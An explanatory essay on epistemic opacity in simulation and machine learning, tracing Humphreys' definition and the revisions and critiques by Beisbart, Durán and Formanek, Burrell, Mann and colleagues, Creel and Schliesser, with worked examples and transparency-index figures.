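# Opacity in machine learning: Paul Humphreys' definition and the accounts of Burrell, Creel and Zednik

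## Humphreys' definition of epistemic opacity

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not fully know how it works. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) coined the term "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations and gave it its standard definition in 2009. It has since become a starting point for work on machine learning. Kathleen Creel and Carlos Zednik both explicitly revise Humphreys' definition, while Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 article on opacity in machine learning does not cite him. Humphreys studied physics, logic and statistics as well as philosophy, and taught at the University of Virginia from 1978 to 2021 (*Paul Humphreys*, University of Virginia, 2022).

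The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works through a mathematical model step by step and approximates the model's behaviour. A weather simulation takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, computes the state a little later, and repeats. People usually write a simulation's rules themselves, often from a physical theory.

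In machine learning, the rules come from data. A learning algorithm is the procedure that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The resulting learned model turns new inputs into outputs, such as an email into the label "spam". Many learned models are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, in which many simple units each multiply incoming numbers by parameters, add the products and pass a result to other units. Researchers sometimes call these networks "black boxes" because they have trouble working out how a network reaches its decisions (Western News, 2025).

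### The anthropocentric predicament

The 2009 definition appears in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few, if any, new philosophical problems. Humphreys answered that computational science moves humans away from the centre of the pursuit of knowledge. Epistemology from Locke to Quine had, with few exceptions, taken the human knower for granted. Humphreys held that a growing number of fields now have better authorities than humans, which leaves people in the "anthropocentric predicament" of having to understand and evaluate scientific methods that "transcend our own abilities". He confined the argument to what he called the hybrid scenario, in which machines do part of the science and humans still deal with the results; a fully automated science would not need to suit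 human minds.

Humphreys saw this opacity as new, though he granted that no single member of a large research team understands all of its work either. He thought the two cases were opaque for very different reasons. A team divides its work among people, whereas the computations in most simulations are "so fast and so complex" that, in practice, no person or group can reproduce or understand them. He dated the change to the 1940s, when electronic computers first automated the route from theory to application.

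Julian Newman has objected that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that well-structured, modular code avoids it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reply that good engineering also produces opacity, because programmers deliberately hide lower-level details they do not need for the task. Someone who understands a program well may therefore be unable to relate it to what the machine physically does. The reply seems right, but it shows only that some opacity survives good practice, not that this opacity matters.

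### The wording of 2004 and of 2009

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys called the link between the first and last states of many simulations opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between. The passage, which Beisbart quotes in *Opacity thought through* (2021), concerns only simulations and gives a reason for calling them opaque without defining the term.

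The 2009 version covers processes of any kind. A process is epistemically opaque, relative to an agent X and a time t, if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". Write R(P) for the set of relevant elements of a process P. The definition then reads:

Opaque(P, X, t) ⇔ there is at least one e in R(P) such that X does not know e at t.

Because of the word "all", a process is opaque even to somebody who knows 999,999 of its million relevant elements, whereas in the 2004 passage Humphreys wrote of *most* steps being out of reach. If R(P) is empty, the process is opaque to nobody. Humphreys mentions in a footnote that one could also define "partially" and "fully" opaque processes, but leaves that to the reader. The natural way would be to call a process fully opaque when X knows none of the relevant elements, and partially opaque when X knows some but not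 all of them.

Humphreys' definition applies to processes. He insists that code becomes a simulation only when it runs. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, infers that algorithms and equations are not opaque in themselves, though a particular process that uses them may be. Anyone who applies the definition to machine learning therefore has to say which process they mean. Training is one process and each run of the learned model is another, and a person may know a good deal about training but little about the runs.

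Humphreys adds a stronger notion, *essential* epistemic opacity. A process has it, for a given X, exactly when X's own nature rules out knowing every relevant element:

Essentially opaque(P, X) ⇔ it is impossible, given X's nature, that X knows every e in R(P).

The definition no longer includes a time variable because the obstacle is X's nature, not what X has learned so far. The order of the terms means that X cannot know all the elements together, though each one may be easy to know. This is the usual situation in a simulation, where a person could check any one addition but there are too many to check them all.

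Commentators disagree about how essential opacity relates to ordinary epistemic opacity. San Pedro treats it as a special case of the ordinary kind, which he calls "weak". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a different kind of opacity, because the obstacle lies in the agent's nature and so stops every agent of that nature. Both points can be correct. If X cannot know all the elements of a process, then X does not know them at any time, so essential opacity entails weak opacity. The reverse does not hold, because a person may never learn the elements of a process that they could have learned.

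The weak notion is easy to satisfy for the same reason. Bookbinding, for example, is opaque to most people who own books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the complaint that calling a technology opaque in this sense conveys nothing distinctive about it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, observes that accounts that follow Humphreys tend to explain opacity by the agent's limitations. Humphreys therefore makes the stronger claim that most processes in computational science are *essentially* opaque to humans.

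### A worked example

If a hypothetical simulation run consisted of 10¹² operations, and a person could check one per second without sleeping or forgetting, checking them all would take about 31,700 years. In eighty years, the person would check about a quarter of one per cent of them. The table varies the agent and the size of an "element", and the last column shows what happens over time.

| Agent | What counts as an element | Number of elements | Time needed | Verdict |
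|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, one element per second | A single operation | 10¹² | About 31,700 years | Opaque throughout life, and essentially opaque |
| A machine, 10⁹ elements per second | A single operation | 10¹² | About 17 minutes | Opaque at first, not opaque afterwards |
| A person, one element per second | A block of a million operations, known by its recorded result | 10⁶ | About 12 days | Opaque at first, not opaque afterwards |
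| A person, one element per second | The whole run, known by its output | 1 | One second | Not opaque once the person has read the output |

Ten thousand people who split the 10¹² operations between them would finish in a little over three years, so the run is not beyond every group of humans, if a group can count as an agent that knows things. With 10¹⁸ operations, the same group would need about three million years. Beisbart raises the further possibility, which he finds in Humphreys' 2004 book and elsewhere, that the proper agent today is a human coupled with a machine. He leaves open what opacity would then mean.

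The 2009 definition does not settle what counts as an element. Beisbart takes his examples from HadCM3, a British Met Office climate model that advances in half-hour steps. A run covering 400 years has about seven million steps, each containing a great many arithmetical operations. Under this definition, the element could be either the half-hour step or the single multiplication.

### Beisbart's objections

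The person in the third row of the table has read a million results without checking that any of them is correct. Whether she knows the elements depends on what knowing an element means, and Beisbart complains that Humphreys never says. It could mean knowing that the element exists, what function it has in the computation, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is right. Each reading gives a different notion of opacity.

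Beisbart finds "epistemically relevant" no clearer. Humphreys says in a footnote that relevance depends on the kind of process, and elsewhere gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. Beisbart replies that kinds of process have nothing epistemic about them. People investigate the same process with different aims, and their aims decide what they need to know. Defining relevance by the agent's own interests would be worse, because it would make opacity arbitrary. A user who cares only about tomorrow's forecast has no interest in anything inside the simulation, so R(P) would be empty for her and the process would stop being opaque just because she is incurious.

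The definition also faces a dilemma, because a simulation turns out not to be opaque whether its elements are large or small. Large elements, such as the computed state of the system at a given time, look relevant, but a scientist can know them, since their results appear in the output she studies anyway. If the elements are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Humphreys himself notes the long-standing question of whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens between input and output. Beisbart asks why scientists should need that knowledge for a simulation if they may rely on an instrument without it.

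The second half of the dilemma seems weaker than the first. One wrong addition can introduce errors into everything computed from it, so a person who wants to establish that the output is correct has a reason to care about every addition, even trivial ones. But this answer depends on the person having a specific aim, and Humphreys' definition does not specify one. Zednik later supplies aims by tying the relevant elements to the person's role. The complaint about "know" is harder to answer without rewriting the definition.

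### Steps that nobody can survey

Durán and Formanek rewrite Humphreys' definition. They treat the process as a justification, an argument from the premises of the simulation to its result, and the relevant elements as the steps of that argument. To know the steps, an agent must have access to them and be able to survey them, which means checking them against rules. She lacks access if the computer generates and discards the steps too quickly. Under their formula, a process is opaque to her when she does not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them, although their discussion suggests that either failure would be enough.

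A justification is surveyable if it has finite length and an agent can check it in finite time. Taken literally, that would make the 10¹² operations of the example surveyable, since 31,700 years is finite. Durán and Formanek avoid this by letting the amount of time depend on the agent. What counts as a step also depends on the agent. Someone who understands a half-adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits, may treat its internal workings as a single justified step. If she knows the rest of the hardware equally well and writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world", its execution is not opaque to her.

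To define essential opacity, Durán and Formanek have to say what "impossible" means. Logical impossibility is too strong, because there is no contradiction in a human surveying a trillion steps. Metaphysical impossibility would require an agreed theory of human nature, and physical impossibility depends on the physical theory one adopts. They settle on a common-sense reading, which covers what people cannot do with finite time, space and mental capacity. Humphreys' weak notion concerns what an agent *does not* know, while their rewritten version concerns what she *cannot* survey, so a short program that nobody has bothered to read is opaque for Humphreys and transparent for them. This change removes most of the difference between weak and essential opacity. Durán and Formanek come close to saying so, since in their version essential opacity mainly adds that the agent is human.

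They argue that researchers may still believe a simulation's result when it comes from a process that mostly yields true results, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the program, a record of successful use or expert knowledge, none of which requires surveying the simulation's steps.

Beisbart accepts that the repair removes the unclarities. Knowing a step now means checking that it is correct, and nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided into steps. He has two other objections. The first is that opacity in this sense is a problem modellers already know about. They know that they cannot verify a simulation by hand, so they test programs against known solutions.

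Beisbart's other complaint rests on a thought experiment. Susan, a super-scientist, knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable exceeded 0.8 at one step and 1 at the next. But she may not grasp that the later value came out as it did because of the earlier value and the values of two other variables. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. She has knowledge without understanding, and he thinks the simulation is still opaque to her in the ordinary sense of the word.

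A defender of Humphreys could reply that the connections between steps are also relevant elements, so Susan does not know all the relevant elements. The 2009 wording permits this reply. But "element" then covers whatever a critic can show to be missing, and people can no longer use the definition to work out in advance what to look for.

### Understanding and degrees

Beisbart proposes a definition that does not refer to elements. An application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose, and a method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are. He means scientists who have built the set-up and just used it for the first time. He borrows an account of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, on which understanding includes being able to infer how the outcome would change if its causes changed,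 and what change in the causes would produce a different outcome. HadCM3 predicted a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who understood why could say roughly how a different treatment of clouds would have changed that figure, or what would have produced 0.32 metres instead. Scientists can run the model again with altered settings, but Beisbart replies that this takes a great deal of computing time and that the intuition people acquire from many runs is mostly qualitative.

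The proposal explains Susan's case, and Beisbart notes that it applies to machine learning as well as to simulation. But Humphreys' X could be anybody, while the proposal fixes the agent as an average scientist at first use. The definition can therefore no longer be used to describe a process as opaque to a customer but not to the engineer who built it.

Opacity has degrees for Beisbart, and San Pedro argues that it can have them on Humphreys' own definitions. Two agents may know different amounts about one process, and one agent may learn more over time. Essential opacity then sets a floor: the agent can reduce the opacity, but her nature prevents her from removing it. San Pedro illustrates reduction with a pendulum of length L, whose angle θ obeys

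d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This equation has no solution in elementary functions, and he treats it as a case for numerical simulation. For small swings sin θ is close to θ, and with that replacement the equation has the exact solution θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. A person can follow every step of that derivation. Expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one.

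The small-angle formula may instead have replaced one process with another, since it holds only for small angles and the simulation of large swings is as opaque as before. San Pedro considers the related objection that the simplified case is no longer a computer simulation, and answers that this depends on how broadly one uses the term. He also concedes that the opacity may have moved into the expert knowledge. His general argument that opacity comes in degrees does not depend on the pendulum, but he offers no way to measure those degrees. The obvious measure is the share of relevant elements that the agent does not know, but that share depends on how finely one divides the process into elements, so the problem of relevance returns.

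### Big data and language models

Humphreys later developed the idea differently with Rafael Alvarado (not the Ramón Alvarado who writes on simulations). Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, discuss big data as both a form of commerce and a new form of knowledge. In their definition, as quoted by Beisbart, a representation is opaque if it does not present the states of a system in a way open to "explicit scrutiny, analysis, interpretation, and understanding by humans". It is also opaque if the rules for moving between those states are not open to humans in this way.

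The 2017 definition replaces the process in the 2009 version with a representation and the agent X with humans in general, and it drops the time and the relevant elements. It also adds understanding, which Humphreys had mentioned in 2009 but left out of that year's definition. Beisbart welcomes the move towards ordinary usage but doubts that the new definition works for simulations, which involve several layers of representation. His counterexample is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Anyone can understand the states and the rules, but it is very hard to understand how a given pattern came about. Because the 2017 article does not discuss simulations, Beisbart takes the 2009 definition as Humphreys' mature view of them.

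The philosopher Eric Schliesser has recently applied "Humphreys opacity" to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, credits Humphreys with recognizing early that inscrutability alone need not count against the usefulness of connectionist models (then the name for neural networks), since physicists were already using simulations they could not follow in detail. In a later post, Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and that it is far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards. He worries most about failures, because a language model somewhere in the chain of events makes it much harder to work back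 to the cause, as investigators do after an air crash.

Schliesser uses "Humphreys opacity" to mean the inability of a decision-maker or responsible agent to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output. He presents this as a paraphrase, but it changes Humphreys' definition in several ways. Like Durán and Formanek, he replaces ignorance with inability. He also replaces the moment t with a deadline and the relevant elements with "the steps", and he adds that the input and output must be known and the output desirable, which Humphreys did not require. He chose this phrasing because he regards the ignorance as mostly practical, a trade-off between the value of the output and what it takes to observe how it is produced, and because he wants a term that also fits social and natural processes. In a footnote to the later post, he acknowledges that Humphreys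 opacity, as he describes it, is only one kind of epistemic opacity.

The difference became clear when a reader asked whether the term also covers cars, televisions and refrigerators, none of which the reader understood. Under the 2009 definition it does, for that reader at that time, if the workings the reader didn't know count as relevant. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the *responsible* agent.

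## Burrell's three forms of opacity

Under Humphreys' definition, a process is opaque to an agent who lacks some knowledge of it, whatever the reason. Jenna Burrell, then at UC Berkeley's School of Information, instead sorted opacity by its causes. *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) deals with systems that classify and rank, such as credit scoring, fraud detection and spam filters. Burrell focuses on the person affected by a system's decision, who doesn't know how the system reached it and often doesn't know what data it used.

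Burrell traces opacity to deliberate secrecy, to technical illiteracy, or to a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. She argues that anyone who wants to prevent harm has to know which of these is the cause, because they require different remedies.

### Secrecy

Companies and governments may hide how a system works to protect trade secrets or avoid regulation. Secrecy may also be better justified, because a spammer who knew how a filter worked could write messages that get past it. Secrecy hides these workings from everyone outside the organisation, including experts, but not from the engineers who built the system.

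Burrell discusses two remedies. The law can require disclosure, or a trusted auditor can examine the system in confidence and report on it. An auditor seems the better choice for spam filters, because publishing how they work would help spammers. A loan applicant who hears that an auditor has approved the lender's system has a reason to trust it, but she still does not know how it decided on her application, so it remains opaque to her in Humphreys' sense.

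Recent evidence suggests that secrecy among AI developers is common and may be growing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, with scores ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The average score was 58 in 2024. For 2025, the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 40, and the website gives 41. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

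The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers added new indicators in 2025 and made several old ones stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report, which does not depend on the indicators, fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

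Publishing a model's weights, the parameters on the connections between its units, does not guarantee openness either. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish theirs but scored 26 and 32 respectively. Outsiders can inspect every weight of such a model and still not know what data produced it, so they may learn a lot about its runs but little about its training. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models scored, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and newer ones have since replaced them. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a company could in principle score 100 for a model that its own engineers cannot explain.

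### Technical illiteracy

Disclosure does not help people who cannot read what a company discloses. Reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most people subject to automated decisions lack. Burrell discusses teaching more people to program and to understand how computers process information as a remedy.

This remedy is slow, and it has a limit in machine learning. The code of a learning algorithm can be short and clear, and a student might follow it after one course, but the learned model's decisions depend on weights that the code does not contain.

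### The mismatch with human reasoning

The last form of opacity affects even people who have both the access and the technical training. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, 2020). Each input property that a model takes into account, such as a pixel or a word, is one dimension. Training adjusts the weights on all these dimensions to reduce the model's errors, and usually nothing in the procedure requires a weight or group of weights to correspond to an idea that a person would use.

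Burrell distinguishes this form of opacity from the difficulty of reading a very long program written by a large team. The code and the data may each be easy to understand, but the way they interact is complex. She demonstrates this with two examples.

The first example is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels, so the network takes 64 numbers as input. It passes them to 25 hidden nodes, the units between input and output. Each hidden node has one weight per pixel, which gives this layer 1,600 weights. Drawing a node's weights as a small picture shows which pixels it responds to. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from a 1 would probably mention strokes, such as the bar across the top, but the pictures show no strokes that a person would name. The weights also differ between two training runs on the same data.

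The missing strokes are better evidence than the difference between the runs, because two runs could reach the same solution with the hidden nodes in a different order. Training usually starts from random weights, and the order of the hidden nodes does not affect the output. Any network with 25 hidden nodes therefore has 25! (about 1.6 × 10²⁵) equivalent versions that differ only in which node has which role.

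Burrell's other example is a spam filter with a dictionary of 1,899 words and a weight for each. A linear filter of this kind computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉ + b,

where xᵢ is 1 if word *i* occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. It labels the message as spam if the score is high enough. In Burrell's filter "our" has a weight of 0.500810 and "click" 0.464474, while "Nigeria" has −0.001861. A word that many people associate with email fraud thus counts very slightly *against* a message being spam, and "our" counts about 269 times as much in the other direction. Burrell also tried a scam email of the well-known Nigerian type. The filter let it through once the references to money and the word "please" were gone.

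Neither example involves secrecy or great size, and a competent reader could go through all the weights in an afternoon. The examples are useful because they show that full access and expertise do not guarantee an explanation in familiar terms. But the spam filter seems a weak example of opacity. Anyone who has the weights can calculate how much each word contributed to a classification and which deletions would reverse it, which comes close to what Beisbart means by understanding an outcome. All that is missing is a reason why "our" should matter, beyond the fact that it helped to separate the messages in the training data. The example shows that the filter classifies messages on different grounds than a person would, but it does not show that people cannot find out what those grounds are.

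The digit network is the more convincing case because its hidden nodes combine their inputs in ways that are harder to trace, but it cannot show that larger networks lack features people could name. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes work by David Bau and colleagues on networks that generate pictures, including pictures of churches. Some units detected trees, and when the researchers switched them off, trees disappeared from the pictures. A network with 25 hidden nodes and 64 pixels may be too small to develop anything similar. Zednik adds that this method works only when a feature depends on a few units, and that in large networks it is likely to depend on many. Burrell's small network therefore provides little evidence either way about whether large models have features people could name.

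Burrell discusses simpler models, tests for discrimination and avoiding machine learning altogether as responses to the mismatch. A designer can simplify a model by limiting the properties it takes into account, though this may make it less accurate. A test for discrimination can reveal unequal treatment without explaining it. For example, an auditor might compare how often a lender's system rejects equally creditworthy applicants from two groups, without examining the model's weights. The auditor would still need access to the system or its records, which secrecy may prevent. In some critical areas, it may be best not to use machine learning.

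Only simplification makes a learned model less opaque. The tests are meant to control the effects of opacity without reducing it, an approach similar to Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism.

### Who cites whom

Burrell does not mention Humphreys in her text or reference list. She starts from legal and social science research on algorithms, such as the work of the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Similarities between her forms of opacity and Humphreys' definition are therefore not evidence that she was revising it.

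The two literatures were largely separate at the time. Symons and Alvarado (2016) published *Can we trust Big Data?* in the same journal as Burrell's article, later that year. They complained that critical data studies, the social study of big data, had "neglected highly relevant recent work in philosophy of science", and they set out Humphreys' definitions for its readers.

Creel and Zednik both cite Humphreys and Burrell. Creel discusses only one of Burrell's three forms, the mismatch between machine learning's mathematics and human reasoning, and sets aside secrecy and users' lack of understanding. She also thanks Humphreys for comments and discussion. Zednik bases his analysis on Humphreys' 2009 definition and cites Burrell on why users distrust machines they do not understand. The preprints of Creel's and Zednik's articles do not cite each other.

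### A reconstruction in Humphreys' terms

Burrell did not apply Humphreys' definition to her three forms, but secrecy and illiteracy fit it easily because both vary with the agent X. A secret credit-scoring system can be opaque to the applicant but not to the engineer. If the company publishes the system, it may stop being opaque to a programmer while remaining opaque to an applicant who cannot read code.

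The remedies address different parts of Humphreys' definition. Disclosure gives X access to relevant elements, education changes what X is able to know, and a simpler model replaces the process P with one that has fewer elements. The definition does not distinguish these cases, so Burrell's causes are a useful addition for anyone trying to reduce opacity.

Secrecy and technical illiteracy are not forms of what Humphreys calls essential opacity, which results from the agent's own nature. People can learn to program, and a company's refusal to disclose its code is not a fact about the nature of the person trying to understand it. The mismatch between machine learning's mathematics and human reasoning is a better candidate, because it affects even experts and seems to result from how humans think.

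The digit network counts against equating the mismatch Burrell describes with opacity in Humphreys' sense. If the network's relevant elements are its weights, a person who reads one per second can read the hidden layer's 1,600 weights in about 27 minutes. She can also work through the sums for a given image. The mismatch remains even though the process need not be opaque to her in Humphreys' sense.

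A program may also be opaque even though people wrote every line in terms they understood. Symons and Alvarado consider an ordinary program of 1,000 lines with a conditional ("if … then … else") in every tenth line. If each of the 100 conditionals doubles the number of possible paths through the program, there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion paths per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. If the paths are the relevant elements, the program is essentially opaque to humans.

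A defender of the equivalence could reply that the relevant elements of the digit network include what each hidden node *means*. But a node may have no meaning that a person could express. Then there is no meaning for the expert to be ignorant of, so Humphreys' definition does not apply. The mismatch is closer to the failure of understanding in Beisbart's example of Susan, the super-scientist.

Large models have both problems. A model with a trillion weights has as many weights as the hypothetical simulation run had operations, so if the weights are relevant, their number alone makes the model essentially opaque to an individual. The mismatch is a further problem. Burrell's account includes both, since she attributes this form of opacity both to the characteristics of machine learning and to the scale at which it becomes useful.

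Even then, the opacity is relative to someone. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with them. Burrell's mismatch is a relation between the system and the person, so a being that reasoned differently might not face it. The limit may also change over time, since Zednik reads Humphreys' "impossible" as a practical matter of time, money and computing power. On that reading, better techniques for explaining models could reduce what is impossible to know.

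### Eight sources instead of three

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) object in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that Burrell's remedies cover only some of the causes of opacity. They distinguish eight sources of opacity and sort them into three groups. Architectural sources lie in the system's structure, analytical sources in a lack of means to analyse the system, and socio-technical sources in the social arrangements around the system. The third column of the table, which compares their sources with Burrell's forms, is not part of their taxonomy.

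| Source | Group | Nearest form in Burrell | Some of the suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Architectural | Mismatch, especially its scale | Simplify the model or the explanation |
| Foreign representation | Architectural | Mismatch | Match internal patterns to human concepts |
| Missing skills and background knowledge | Analytical | Technical illiteracy | Education, explanations for particular groups |
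| Missing tools | Analytical | None | Develop the tools |
| Lacking resources | Analytical | None | Find more resources, or use a cheaper model |
| Epistemic dependence (reliance on colleagues' expertise) | Socio-technical | None | Collaborate, or defer to experts |
| Lost knowledge | Socio-technical | None | Reverse engineering, documentation |
| Intentional concealment | Socio-technical | Secrecy | Law, open-source software, whistle-blowing |

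The most useful change for machine learning is separating complexity from foreign representation. Mann and colleagues divide foreign representation into two cases. In the first, a network stores a familiar concept, such as "tree", in an unfamiliar way, and researchers can try to find it. In the second, the network responds to patterns that mean nothing to people, who may need to invent a concept or accept an approximation. Burrell's digit network could be either, because a familiar pattern may be spread across several nodes even if no strokes are visible in the weights of any single node.

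Burrell's three forms do not include opacity caused by lost knowledge. Many businesses still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, and the programmers who understand it are retiring. Even trained programmers may be unable to read the code, although nobody is keeping it secret.

Mann and colleagues also criticise Humphreys for defining opacity by what an agent knows or can know, because improving the agent is not always the best way to deal with a very opaque system. This is fair practical advice but hardly an objection to the definition, which implies no particular remedy. Simplifying the process can also make a person able to know all its relevant elements.

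Burrell's three forms of opacity can be used to find the source of opacity in a given case. One first asks whether someone is concealing the system, and then whether it is opaque to the relevant experts. If the experts understand it, the likely cause is that laypeople lack skills, knowledge or tools. If they don't, possible causes include complexity and foreign representation. Concealment can leave the second question unanswered, because the experts who could answer it may all work for the organisation that is hiding the system.

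## Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel writes about systems that remain opaque even to skilled people with full access. Burrell attributed this kind of opacity to the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. One of Creel's examples is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Its detectors register about 600 million collisions a second, and software keeps only about 100 of them. Physicists were considering neural networks for this sorting, but some objected because nobody would be able to reconstruct why a network had kept one collision and discarded another.

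In 2004 Humphreys advised scientists who cannot remove opacity to treat the connection between a model and its solutions as a black box and improve the model by trial and error. Creel agrees that a system's record of success matters and that some opacity will remain, but she rejects the advice because scientists need transparency to explain things and to find errors.

Creel's argument about explanation relies on mechanistic accounts, on which people explain something by identifying its parts and the causal relations between them. Someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot do this. The argument has a gap, because the parts of a program are not the parts of the phenomenon it is used to study. A physicist who understood every part of a collision classifier would know how it sorts collisions, but might learn little about why particles collide as they do.

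The argument about errors is stronger. Scientists can often check a computation only with another computation, so a plausible but wrong result can go unnoticed until somebody examines how the program produced it. Creel calls such unwanted results and behaviours artefacts.

### Where Humphreys goes wrong

In his 2004 book, Humphreys called a process transparent when a person can break it down into modular steps, each methodologically acceptable both alone and in combination with the others. Creel first objects to his description of computations as too fast for people to follow. She argues that this is true of even the simplest calculation on a modern computer, which a programmer can understand a moment later from the code and the logs. She is right, although Humphreys' 2009 definition does not mention speed and allows an agent to learn the elements of the process afterwards.

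Humphreys also wrote that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. Creel replies that checking a long program step by step could take more than a lifetime, however slowly or quickly it ran. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton avoids this problem by requiring that a person be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction "in reasonable time". Humphreys' notion of essential opacity already covers programs that are too long for a person to check.

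A person who has traced one path from input to output may know little about the rest of the program. The only path she can follow might lead straight to an error message, and she cannot follow every path because the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Creel concludes that she needs a map of the program's components and their interactions, from which she can work out how the program will treat inputs nobody has tried. Humphreys could answer that his definition applies to processes, not programs, and that a person who has traced one run does know that process. Creel has therefore changed the subject from the run to the program. The change is sensible because people who maintain a program or rely on it care about future runs, but it does not reveal a mistake in Humphreys' definition.

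Creel's last objection is the most damaging, because it would apply even to a being with unlimited time. Humphreys expected anyone who had decomposed a process to have an explicit algorithm as well. Creel points out that programmers can always decompose a program in a trivial sense, since they can trace its execution and most code comes in modules. But the result may depend on many steps acting together, and a list of the steps does not show how much each one contributed. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan has likewise checked every computation without understanding the outcome.

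### Algorithm, code and run

Creel divides transparency into three forms, drawing partly on levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

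Creel takes her example of missing functional transparency from Lenhard and Winsberg's *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010). A global climate model combines sub-models of systems such as the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. Programmers make these work together with *kludges*, local fixes that have no theoretical justification. Later components come to depend on earlier fixes, and the sub-models interact while the program runs. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to say how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. For Creel, kludges make the algorithm itself uncertain, because a climate model may appear to follow a tidy set of rules when its fixes have changed what it computes.

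Lenhard and Winsberg's pessimism seems exaggerated. O'Loughlin's *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023) describes how scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model gave surface temperatures that were too high when they used new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the change mainly to the components that simulate clouds. A sceptic could object that the clouds were at fault only in combination with everything else in the model. O'Loughlin answers that the same objection could be made to any diagnosis, so no evidence could count against it. The case supports Creel's more moderate view that people can find an artefact without making the whole system transparent.

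Her example for structural transparency is the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study how the universe expands. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (Krause, Eifler, Zuntz and colleagues, 2017) describes two independent programs built for the same analysis. One used the cosmology package CAMB and the other used a rival package, CLASS. The first comparisons revealed coding errors, and later ones led the team to check numerical details such as the accuracy of integration. The team compared the whole programs, so the errors may have been outside CAMB and CLASS, although Creel presents them as errors that had gone unnoticed in widely used software.

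It is also unclear how much structural transparency the team needed. If two programs give different results, something is wrong, even if nobody understands either program. But to find the error, Krause and colleagues compared intermediate results such as distances and growth factors, and varied each of 27 parameters while holding the other 26 fixed. To do this, they had to know what the parts of each program were supposed to compute.

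Creel illustrates run transparency with balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Powerful cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescopes' electronics and corrupt the data. The algorithm may be right and the code may implement it correctly, so examining them would not reveal the error. Engineers therefore use circuits that resist such flips and can detect and repair those that occur.

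### Whether each form can occur alone

Creel claims that a person can have any one of the three forms without the others. The claim holds for functional transparency. Someone may know that a program sorts names by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists without having seen its code or knowing anything about the machine it runs on. The claim is also plausible for run transparency, at least in part. A technician may know which bits a cosmic ray flipped, and what data a telescope was recording, without knowing the algorithm that processes the data.

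Creel claims that a person can have structural transparency without functional transparency. But if structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out an algorithm, anyone who has it must already know which algorithm that is. Creel argues that a line-by-line decomposition of the code need not reveal the algorithm. Yet she also says that reading the code is not enough for structural transparency, which requires understanding how the code brings about its result. Her argument therefore shows only that people can read a program without functional transparency.

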